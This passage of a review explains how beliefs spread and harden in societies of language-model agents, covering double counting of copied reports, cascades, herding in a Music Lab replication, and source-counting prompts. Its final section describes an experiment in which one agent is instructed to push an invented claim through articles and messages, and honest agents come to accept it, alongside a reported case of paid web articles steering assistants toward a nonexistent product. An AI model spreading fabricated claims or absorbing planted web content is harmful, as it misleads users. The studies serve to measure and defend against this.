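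Suppose, as before, that each diner's own meal points to the restaurant's true quality 65% of the time, and that each rating conveys the diner's full belief. The second diner has seen the first diner's bad rating and had a bad meal himself, so he is 77.5% sure that the restaurant is bad. If the first diner then combines his belief with her own as though they were independent, she becomes 86.5% sure, which would be right after three bad meals, but there were only two.

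She could correct this by dividing his odds by 1.86, the factor that came from her, and combining the result with her own evidence. But she can do this only if she knows he read her rating. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy have an administrator who can see who read whom make the correction, and they identify which communication patterns allow an exact one. Their method does not cover networks the administrator cannot see.

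Data incest can occur only when an opinion can reach the same person twice. The first diner's opinion reached her later self through her own memory and again through the second diner. Belief propagation, which calculates probabilities by passing messages around a network of related variables, has a similar problem. It is exact when the network has no loops, but loops make it count some messages more than once, so its results become approximate. An agent society has many loops because agents talk in both directions and remember what they said.

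*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) extends the analysis to language models. In each agent, a language model reduces a text to a few simple outputs, and a separate program uses Bayes' theorem to update the agent's belief and choose an action. The paper uses models of word-of-mouth learning and asynchronous learning, in which agents act and hear from one another at different times, to explain both data incest and model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' output. Because the update is an explicit calculation, an engineer can find where an opinion enters it twice. In Smallville, by contrast, one model reads all the retrieved records and writes the agent's next action, so any weighing of the evidence happens inside the model.

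### Persuasion bias

In 2003 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel used the term "persuasion bias" for people's failure to account for repetition in what they hear. In their model, people repeatedly average their own estimate with those of the people they listen to, and treat information they have already heard as new.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Pia each guess how many years a bakery has been open. Ruth says 60, and Omar and Pia each say 30. They are equally reliable, so the best estimate is the average, 40. Ruth talks to both of the others, but Omar and Pia talk only to her. In each round, everyone averages their current estimate with the ones they hear.

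| Round | Ruth | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Eventually | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

After one round, Ruth has heard every guess and has the best answer. She then hears 45 from both neighbours and averages again, although their new estimates already include her 60. The group settles on 42.9 because Ruth's first guess gets a weight of 3/7 instead of 1/3. She has more influence because more people listen to her, although she knows no more than they do. All three agree, and if they treat each round as fresh evidence, they will be more confident than three guesses justify.

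People show the same tendency in experiments. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that many participants treated correlated messages as independent. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil reported in 2019 that readers were about as convinced by several articles that relied on one primary source as by several that relied on different ones.

### Do language models discount copies?

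In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested four language models as judges of news claims about invented people. Because the people were invented, the models had to rely on the reports. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each judge accepted as true.

| Reports shown to the judge | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
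|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten identical copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated three reprints of a report as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report. When phi4 was also allowed to answer "unsure", it did so for about two-thirds of the claims with one report, but it accepted 96% of the claims with three copies.

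Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the copies were worded differently. This matters for agent societies, where a claim is rarely repeated word for word because each agent's model rewrites it. Llama 3.2 instead accepted identical copies more often than reworded ones, so the effect of wording depends on the model.

A judge that used the one-source note correctly would accept repeated claims only as often as it accepts a single report, but none of the four did. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly reacted to the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected everything, including true claims about invented people, apparently because it treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than as information about the number of sources. The two smaller models also accepted ten copies less often than three, which simple counting cannot explain. None of the four was a leading model by late 2026, so these results may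 not hold for newer ones.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies before the judge read anything. A program grouped near-identical articles into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report in each. In a simulated news stream where each lie arrived as one original and ten copies, the filter cut the share of lies that the judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It also cut the share of truths they accepted, by an average of at most 4.2 points.

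Counting chains without a judge worked badly because the program recognised only 92% of lightly edited copies. Its chance of missing at least one of ten copies was therefore 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. It counted each missed copy as a second source, so a rule that accepted any claim with two sources accepted 57% of the lies.

The same program recognised none of the articles that three language models had reworded. The researchers therefore added a test that compares names, dates and numbers, and treats a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had written by adding to a shared source. It would also work poorly on conversation, because it treats any text without names, numbers or quotations as a copy. If two witnesses independently said "The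 bakery is closing", the test would flag the second as a copy.

### Recognising a shared source and using it

Newer models often do better if the text states where each report came from. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which observers disagree about a fact and messengers pass on what the observers recorded. They first repeated a report, then had another speaker pass on the same evidence, and then gave that speaker separate evidence. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each change moved the choices of six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. A negative figure means choices moved in the opposite direction.

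| Model | Same report repeated | Another speaker, same evidence | Speaker given separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

Separate evidence had the largest effect on all 11 models with results for this test, which is better than treating every speaker as a new source. However, the disputed questions in this part of the test have no right answer, so the figures show what moved a model but not whether it moved by the right amount.

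The researchers also asked the models where each message came from. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question correctly, yet separate evidence moved GPT-5.4 by 75 points and Qwen3.8-27B by only 20. In another model, Qwen3.5-9B, adding a written principle for weighing evidence to an organised list of the facts raised the effect from 36 to 58 points. A model may therefore correctly identify that reports share a source but make little use of that information, and prompts can change how much it uses.

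*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in medicine, where one clinical trial can lead to several publications. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, calls for reviewers to link such publications and treat the study as the unit of evidence. Language models gave publications from the same trial too much credit, and they did not always take the connection into account even when they recognised it. The paper also cites another study, GroupQA, which found that paraphrased repetition can persuade models more than distinct supporting documents do.

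A second message sometimes has less effect than the first, but this does not prove that the model has recognized it as a copy. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) propose that when a message suggests an answer, the model's earlier confidence in that answer is multiplied by a constant factor below 1, and the message then adds a fixed amount of support. A perfectly rational reader would keep all of its earlier confidence, which corresponds to a factor of 1. On arithmetic problems, they measured factors between 0.20 and 0.65.

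Suppose the factor is 0.4 and the first message raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of an answer by 1 unit. A second message with the same content then adds 0.4, and a third adds 0.16. The formula gives the second message the same weight whether it is a copy or comes from an independent source. The right increase is 0 for a copy and 1 for an equally good independent source, so the model would give a copy too much weight and an independent source too little. Kawada and Kellis report that, in a project with more than ten million trials on 12 models, successive messages had the diminishing effect their formula predicts.

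They also found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily if they were already inclined to give it. In Smallville, all the agents ran on the same model. If Omar misreads a closed shutter as a sign of bankruptcy, Ruth may well be inclined to make the same mistake, so his report will persuade her more than it should. Their errors are correlated even if they have never spoken, so removing copies of a claim cannot fix this.

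### Telling models to count each source once

A simple remedy is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on problems for which they could calculate the right answer. Each problem, or "world", has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issue three reports each. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied how strongly errors within a source were correlated. At a dependence of 0, the three reports share a source label but err independently, like three reporters from one newspaper who visit the bakery on different days. At a dependence of 1, the reports are always identical, like one article printed three times. The other two levels are 0.3 and 0.6. Each level has 744 worlds, for a total of 2,976.

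The model's instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows the effect of this rule when all six reports are "yes" and the starting odds are even.

| Dependence within a source | Correct belief | Counting all six reports | Counting one report per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.775 |
| 0.3 | 0.892 | 0.976 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | 0.829 | 0.976 | 0.775 |
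| 1 | 0.775 | 0.976 | 0.775 |

Counting matching reports once is exactly right when they are copies (dependence 1), but at any lower level of dependence it discards real evidence. If three reporters visited the bakery separately and all found it closing, treating them as one witness leaves a reader too doubtful. Counting every report separately is right when the reports are independent (dependence 0), but at any higher level it counts some evidence more than once. Averaged over all possible patterns of reports, counting every report is more accurate at dependence 0 and 0.3, and counting once is more accurate at 0.6 and 1.

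Shao and colleagues gave the models the reliability of the reports, the level of dependence and the source of each report. They scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability. The table shows how much the instruction improved (+) or worsened (−) the average score of four models.

| Dependence | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
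| 0 | −0.044 | −0.044 | −0.030 | +0.014 |
| 0.3 | about −0.023 | about −0.023 | −0.007 | no clear effect |
| 0.6 | about −0.012 | about −0.012 | +0.010 | no clear effect |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.030 | no clear effect |

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. With it, they followed the rule in every world, so their answers had the rule's errors. Their loss of 0.044 means they were typically off by about 21 percentage points.

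Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of dependence. The instruction helped when dependence was high, because the rule's errors were then smaller than Haiku's own, but they were larger when dependence was low.

GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability in the prompt. When dependence was 0, the instruction moved it somewhat closer to the right answer, even though it matched the rule in only one of the 415 worlds where the rule gave something other than the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether a model obeyed the instruction would have ranked first the two models that the instruction harmed most, and Luna last.

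These results for individual models are descriptive and were not among the study's two preregistered tests. The same instruction improved the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B at every level of dependence. It hurt Gemma 3 27B, also open-weight, when dependence was 0 and helped it when dependence was 1.

The loss also depends on how a rule chooses what to keep. At dependence 0, keeping the majority view of each source's three reports instead of the earliest report cuts the rule's average error from 0.045 to 0.019. The earliest report may be the odd one out, in which case the rule discards two better ones. Shao and colleagues also tried a note without numbers, saying that a copy adds nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped less than the instruction did where the instruction worked. Arranging the reports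 under source headings made little difference on average.

Any such rule can also weaken evidence that should count in full. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that statements about sources could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 units of log-odds. A loss of 0.12 would lower a reader's confidence from 65% to about 62%.

The near-perfect answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol depended on information that agent memories seldom contain. In a smaller follow-up with 998 worlds, the researchers described dependence only in words and withheld the exact parameters. The two models then matched the correct probability in only 319 and 435 worlds, respectively, compared with all 998 when they had the parameters. Ruth's program has even less information. Her records contain no reliability figure or level of dependence, and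 if the program has rewritten them, they may not name a source either. If each of her neighbours is right 65% of the time, the correct belief after three matching reports could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.865.

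## How early choices can fix later ones

A group can settle on the wrong answer even when all its members weigh the evidence correctly. This can happen in an information cascade, because later people see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Treating copies as separate evidence, by contrast, is an error that a careful enough reader could avoid.

### The cascade model of 1992

The standard account comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their simplest model has four rules:

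- Everyone chooses between the same two options, and one of them is better for everybody. At the start, each is equally likely to be the better one.
- Each person receives one private signal, a hint about which option is better. It is right with probability p, which is above one half, and people's hints err independently.
- People choose in a fixed order. Each sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier hints.
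- Everyone applies Bayes' theorem correctly and picks the likelier option. Anyone who finds the two equally likely flips a coin.

Nobody in this model wants to fit in, and nobody gains by making the same choice as a neighbour.

Suppose Ruth, Omar, Pia and Lars buy bread in that order, each at either the bakery or the supermarket. The bakery's bread is fresher, but none of them knows this. Each has a hint about which shop's bread is fresher, and each hint is right 70% of the time.

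Ruth has only her hint, so she follows it and goes to the supermarket. The hint happens to be wrong. Anyone who sees her go in can work out what her hint was.

Omar knows Ruth's hint and his own. If both favour the supermarket, he goes there too. If his own favours the bakery, the two hints cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose he ends up at the supermarket.

Pia's hint favours the bakery. She knows what Ruth's hint was, but Omar may have had a supermarket hint or lost a coin flip. She compares how likely their two choices were under each possibility:

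- If the supermarket's bread is fresher: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- If the bakery's bread is fresher: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

The odds are therefore 3.05 to 1 in favour of the supermarket, which puts Pia's belief at 75%. Her own hint divides those odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, leaving 1.31 to 1, or 57%. Pia goes to the supermarket against her own hint, which is the right choice given what she knows.

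Pia would have made the same choice whatever her hint was, so Lars learns nothing from it. He has the same evidence from earlier choices that she had, and he makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. The cascade began with Pia because a hint that is right 70% of the time cannot overturn a belief held with more than 70% confidence.

If Ruth and Omar had gone to different shops, their choices would have cancelled out, and Pia would have followed her own hint, as Ruth did. The table shows how likely each outcome is as more people choose.

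| People who have chosen | Cascade to the better shop | No cascade yet | Cascade to the worse shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 21.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 4.4% | 23.6% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 0.9% | 24.5% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 0.04% | 24.7% |

In the long run, the chance of a wrong cascade is:

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p = 0.7 this is 0.39 ÷ 1.58, or about 0.25. Ruth would be wrong 30% of the time if she followed only her own hint, so the town does barely better than she would alone. If the shoppers could see one another's hints, the majority of 11 hints would be wrong only 7.8% of the time, and larger groups would do better still. Better hints help, but even if they are right 90% of the time, 6% of cascades are wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues also prove that a cascade will almost certainly start eventually under much more general conditions, with many kinds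 of signal and many possible values.

Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behaviour in the same year. People in his model choose from a continuous range of options and get nothing unless they pick exactly the right one. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the wrong cascades in his model depend on that payoff rule. They cite Lee's 1991 result that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. Finely graded choices reveal more about what each person knows than a choice between two shops, which doesn't show how sure the shopper was.

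### Why a cascade is fragile

Even with a thousand people in the supermarket, the crowd's choice rests on the hints of two people at most, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the next shopper has a bakery hint, she is still only 57% sure that the supermarket is better, just as Pia was.

A small amount of public evidence can therefore break the cascade. Suppose the town newsletter recommends the bakery, and its tips are right 65% of the time, less often than a private hint. The tip cuts the odds for the supermarket from 3.05:1 to 1.64:1. A shopper with a bakery hint then puts those odds at 0.70:1, a 41% chance, and goes to the bakery. Shoppers are then following their own hints, so their choices become informative again. Any newsletter that is right more than about 57% of the time would have this effect, however many people had already joined the crowd.

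Cascades are more likely to be correct when new public information keeps arriving. For hints that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if no public information arrives. That rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten. They suggest hybrid corn in a New Mexico village as a possible real example of a reversed cascade. The share of growers who planted it rose from 0 to 60% in two years, then fell to 3% two years later, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

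A well-informed latecomer can also break a cascade, because she trusts her own information more. If she goes first, though, she may start one. When the first person's information is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person copies her and nobody learns anything further. Later people would be better off if her information were slightly less reliable than theirs, because the second person would then use his own.

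This fragility separates a cascade from the double counting of copies. The shoppers in a cascade know that followers add no evidence, so their confidence stays the same as the crowd grows. A shopper who mistook every choice for a separate hint would have odds of about 4,800 to 1 after ten people had gone to the supermarket, and the newsletter would not change her mind. A cascade also doesn't need the kind of loop that causes data incest. But cascades and double counting can combine. Language models often give copies too much weight, so a herd of agents could become harder to shift as it grows, whereas under the 1992 model it would stay easy to shift.

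Sharing reasons would prevent the problem. If every shopper's hint were public, later shoppers could use even the hints that earlier shoppers had ignored, and a long enough run of bakery hints would reverse the crowd. Agents can share their reasons when they talk to one another, but if their memory software keeps only the conclusion of a conversation, the listener, like Pia, knows what others decided but not why.

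### A theorem about language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms*, proved that a certain kind of language-model agent always ends up in a cascade. Like the agents in their 2025 paper, each one combines a language model that condenses texts with a separate Bayesian program. In the 2024 example, agents judge one after another whether a user of an online platform spreads hate speech. Each agent reads a text by the user that no other agent sees, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, such as flagging the user. Later agents see the action but not the text or the model's output, and use it to update a public belief that they all share.

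The theorem states that, with probability 1, the public belief stops changing after some finite point, and every agent from then on takes the same action, whatever it reads. It assumes that the truth about the user is fixed and has finitely many possible values, that the language model has finitely many outputs, and that the agents know how often each output occurs for each possible truth.

The proof first shows that the public belief must eventually settle. The belief already reflects everything the agents expect, so on average an agent's action leaves it unchanged. Such a sequence is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually settle. But as long as an action still depends on what the agent read, seeing that action shifts the log-odds of the belief by at least some fixed amount, because there are only finitely many outputs. A settled belief cannot keep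 making jumps of that size, so from some point on the actions no longer depend on what the agents read.

In their later paper, Jain and Krishnamurthy work out when this happens in a simple case with two possible truths. If the language model is right 80% of the time, agents ignore what they read once the public belief in either answer passes 80%, for the same reason that Pia ignored her hint. They demonstrate this with the model Mixtral-8x7B, which had that accuracy on their training data. Two example runs ended in cascades, one on the wrong answer. The 2024 paper's simulations used artificial users assembled from real comments. In these simulations, agents that started with a strong belief that a user was harmless kept classifying the user as harmless, whether or not it was true.

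The cascade still happens when each agent passes its private readings to the next few agents. It also happens in word-of-mouth learning, where only the first agent in a chain reads a new text and each later agent reads one that the previous agent's model generated. The researchers instead try to delay the cascade. Agents give up some privacy by revealing their readings until the public belief is strong enough, and only then start to follow it. A more accurate language model also delays the cascade, but usually costs more to run.

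The theorem gives no limit on how long a cascade takes to start and no estimate of how often cascades are wrong. The language model serves only as a noisy sensor, and according to the 2024 paper, another kind of network could take its place. The result therefore covers systems that pass a model's outputs to an exact Bayesian calculation, and Smallville is not such a system.

### Music Lab, repeated with language models

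*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known experiment on people to see what language models do when they make the choices themselves. In that experiment, Music Lab, published by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006, participants listened to unfamiliar songs online and could download the ones they liked. The researchers divided them among separate copies of the market, called worlds, each with the same 48 songs. Participants in eight "social influence" worlds saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song, while those in an "independent" world did not. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the influence worlds, especially when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

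The new version used 48 songs that a music generator had just produced, so that no model could know them from its training. The agents read titles and lyrics instead of listening. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres, and took a single turn. It looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. The program added the agent's recommendations to the counts in that world before the next agent took its turn.

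| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with recommendation counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in order of popularity, with recommendation counts |

This comes to 12,960 agents for each model and 168,480 for all 13. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In the influence worlds, agents saw the counts both when they picked titles and when they judged lyrics, so popularity could affect which songs they read as well as what they thought of them.

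#### Two measures of herding

Both measures start from a song's market share, which is its share of all the recommendations in its world. The share of song i in world w is:

p_w(i) = recommendations for song i in world w ÷ all recommendations in world w

**Divergence** measures how far an influence world moved from what the same model chose independently. The researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

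D_w = Σᵢ p_w(i) × log[p_w(i) ÷ p_ind(i)]

Here p_ind(i) is the song's share in the independent world. D is 0 when the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. The researchers add 0.5 to every song's count first, because a song with no recommendations in the independent world could otherwise make D infinite. They then average D over the eight worlds.

**Unpredictability** measures how much the influence worlds differ from one another:

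uᵢ = the average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all 28 pairs of worlds j and k

U = the average of uᵢ over all 48 songs

For comparison, they split the independent world at random into two halves of 720 agents, measure the difference between the halves, and average over 1,000 splits.

An example with two songs and two influence worlds shows why both measures are necessary. Suppose each song gets half the recommendations in the independent world. If song A gets 80% in both influence worlds, D is 0.19 (with natural logarithms) and U is 0. If song A gets 80% in one and 20% in the other, D is still 0.19 in each, but U is 0.6. Agents have moved away from their independent choices in both cases, but the winner depends on the world only in the second.

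#### Results against the human benchmark

Every model's choices diverged from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. The average divergence was about nine times as large as in the original human data under weak influence, and about four times as large under strong influence. Ordering the songs by popularity raised the models' average divergence by 65%, with increases for all 13 models except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

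Unpredictability was close to zero when agents chose independently. Among the eight non-reasoning models, a song's share differed on average by 0.29 percentage points between random halves of the independent world. Under strong influence, it differed by 2.9 points between worlds. The average song's share is 2.1%, so a 2.9-point difference is enough to separate a hit from a song that nobody recommends.

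Reasoning models herded less than non-reasoning models, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Non-reasoning models were also nearly twice as unpredictable as reasoning models and more than twice as unpredictable as people. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

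Models with higher scores on a general capability index also tended to diverge less. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 13 models, these correlations cannot show whether capability itself or some other feature of the stronger models reduces herding.

The researchers also compared two ways of predicting a song's share in an influence world. One used its share in the independent world, a measure of its appeal to that model. The other used its share among the first 30 agents in the influence world to predict its share among the other 690. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match, for people and five of the models.

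| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

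With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices almost entirely determined the outcome, and a song's appeal hardly mattered. This is close to a strict cascade. GPT-5's agents herded, but their own judgement still mattered a great deal. The first 30 agents' choices predicted songs' later shares better than appeal did for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 of them under weak influence. For people, this was true only when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

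Recommendations also became more concentrated on a few songs. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single song gets everything, rose from an average of 0.45 in the independent worlds to 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence. For people in independent worlds it was 0.19, so even before seeing any counts, agents that ran on the same model agreed much more than people did.

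#### Self-correction

An early mistake matters less if the group gradually recovers from it. To test for recovery, Hashemi and colleagues split each influence world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the song ranking based on the later half alone was closer to the independent ranking.

The ranking moved closer to the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average rank correlation between the two rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. The model worlds did not recover consistently. Some moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models did not reliably recover either, although some had less to correct because they had strayed less. The model worlds might still have recovered with more than 720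 agents.

#### Limits of the comparison

The original participants listened to as many songs as they liked and downloaded songs, and the weak-influence version of the site showed the songs in a grid. The agents read lyrics, assessed exactly four songs from a list and made recommendations. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap between people and models. Only an experiment that gives people the agents' task could separate the effects of the task from differences between people and models.

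People also tend to pick items near the top of a list, even when the order is random, but most of the models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore come from list position. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that, if so, the comparison understates how much more the models respond to popularity than people do. But showing the counts might also make models favour the top of the list, so position could explain some of the models' herding under strong influence. Position cannot explain the results under weak influence, where each agent saw the titles in a new random order.

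The four-song limit also mattered because agents could not recommend songs they had not picked, so unpopular songs often got no recommendations. When agents could pick 12 songs, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, though the differences between models remained. Lowering the temperature setting from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes the models' choices less random, did not reduce herding.

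A herd in this experiment is also not wrong in the way a cascade to the worse shop is, because recommending a song is a matter of taste and the agents gained nothing by choosing well. Divergence shows that their choices moved away from what they would have chosen alone, but those choices were not necessarily worse.

Finally, the agents saw only numbers. They had no memory of earlier rounds, exchanged no arguments and never reconsidered a choice. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one. They also warn that harder tasks, social pressure and rewards for agreeing, none of which they tested, could make herding worse.

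## How false claims spread and outlast the agents who started them

The agents in the repeat of Music Lab took one turn each and saw only how often others had recommended a song. Agents in most societies also read arguments, keep memories and publish text that others can find, so a claim can travel further and survive in more places. Yu and colleagues gave their network all these channels to study deliberately false claims. They had in mind a 2026 investigation, which found that paid services had filled the web with articles promoting a smart wristband that did not exist, and that several AI assistants then recommended it.

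### One round of the experiment

The usual group has six agents. The researchers instruct one, the fabricator, to argue for a claim whatever the others say. The other five are "honest", which means only that they have no such instruction. A typical claim is that the pop group IVE added a seventh member named Sohwa in 2024. Every claim adds something invented to a larger set, such as a group's members or a company's products.

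The simulated web starts with background pages on the claim's topic, none of which mentions the invented thing. In round 0, only the fabricator acts, publishing an article of 200 to 300 words and messaging its neighbours. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searches the web, tells its neighbours whether it accepts the claim, rewrites its memory and, if it accepts, publishes a supporting article. The search uses the claim as its query and returns excerpts from the three best-matching pages. Messages are limited to 30 words, and the private note that serves as an agent's memory is limited to 300. The fabricator always accepts the claim, so it adds another article in every round.

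The main measure is the acceptance rate in round t:

R(t) = (honest agents that accept the claim in round t) ÷ (all honest agents)

If four of the five honest agents accept a claim, its acceptance rate is 80%. The fabricator doesn't count, because it accepts by design. Yu and colleagues average this rate over all claims, usually in round 10, and also report how often all the honest agents accept a claim.

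The researchers wrote 540 claims and tested ten models, using the same model for all six agents in most runs. They also varied which agents could message each other. In the fully connected network, every agent could message every other. In the binary tree, messages passed between parents and children, with the fabricator at the top. In the third network, the agents formed two communities, with the fabricator inside one. The networks restricted only messages, and any agent could search the whole web.

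### How widely the claims spread

The models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims when asked about them without messages, memory or search results, and between 33.7% and 96.0% after ten rounds. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 of the claims, in which the fabricator always ran on the small model Qwen3-8B.

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fully connected | Binary tree | Two communities | Fully connected, Qwen3-8B as fabricator |
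|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 85.1 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 30.6 |
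| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 17.6 |

The shape of the network made little difference to the final rate for most models, though it changed the timing. Among the Qwen models, the last honest agent to change its mind did so in round 3.7 on average when the network had two communities, and in round 5.1 when all the agents were connected to one another. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which delays them.

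The last column shows that acceptance depends on which model wrote the false articles. GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models accepted far fewer claims when Qwen3-8B wrote the articles than when a copy of the same model did, while the Llama models accepted more. The most likely reason is that stronger models write more convincing articles, although the two tests used different numbers of claims.

Most honest agents accepted false claims even when they far outnumbered the fabricators. With nine honest agents and one fabricator, all running Qwen3-8B, 83.4% of the honest agents accepted the false claim. With five honest agents, raising the number of fabricators from one to five increased acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%.

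Plausibility mattered more. The next table averages the four Qwen models over the three network shapes.

| Plausibility | Example of a claim | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. | 2.4 | 97.8 |
| Moderate | Amazon runs an internal drone division called Project Bindweed. | 1.3 | 96.0 |
| Low | An expedition catalogued a working computer from 20,000 years ago. | 0.4 | 83.9 |
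| Impossible | A 2024 paper identified the largest prime number. | 0.0 | 82.4 |

The high acceptance rates for plausible claims are less alarming than they look, because companies do release wristbands, the simulated web contained nothing that contradicted the claim, and a person who read an article about the Rowan band would probably believe it too. Accepting the impossible claims is harder to excuse. Alone, the Qwen models accepted none of them, but after reading the fabricated articles they accepted more than four in five. They had enough knowledge to withhold agreement but stopped using it. Other models sometimes did use their knowledge. In one run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent read the article about the largest prime and rejected the claim because Euclid had proved that there are infinitely many primes.

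The false beliefs also affected the agents' advice. After the ten rounds, the researchers asked agents to recommend three items from the set the claim was about, such as three smart wristbands. Between 13.1% and 75.8% of the answers included the invented item, depending on the model and on whether the agent could search again.

### What the loop adds

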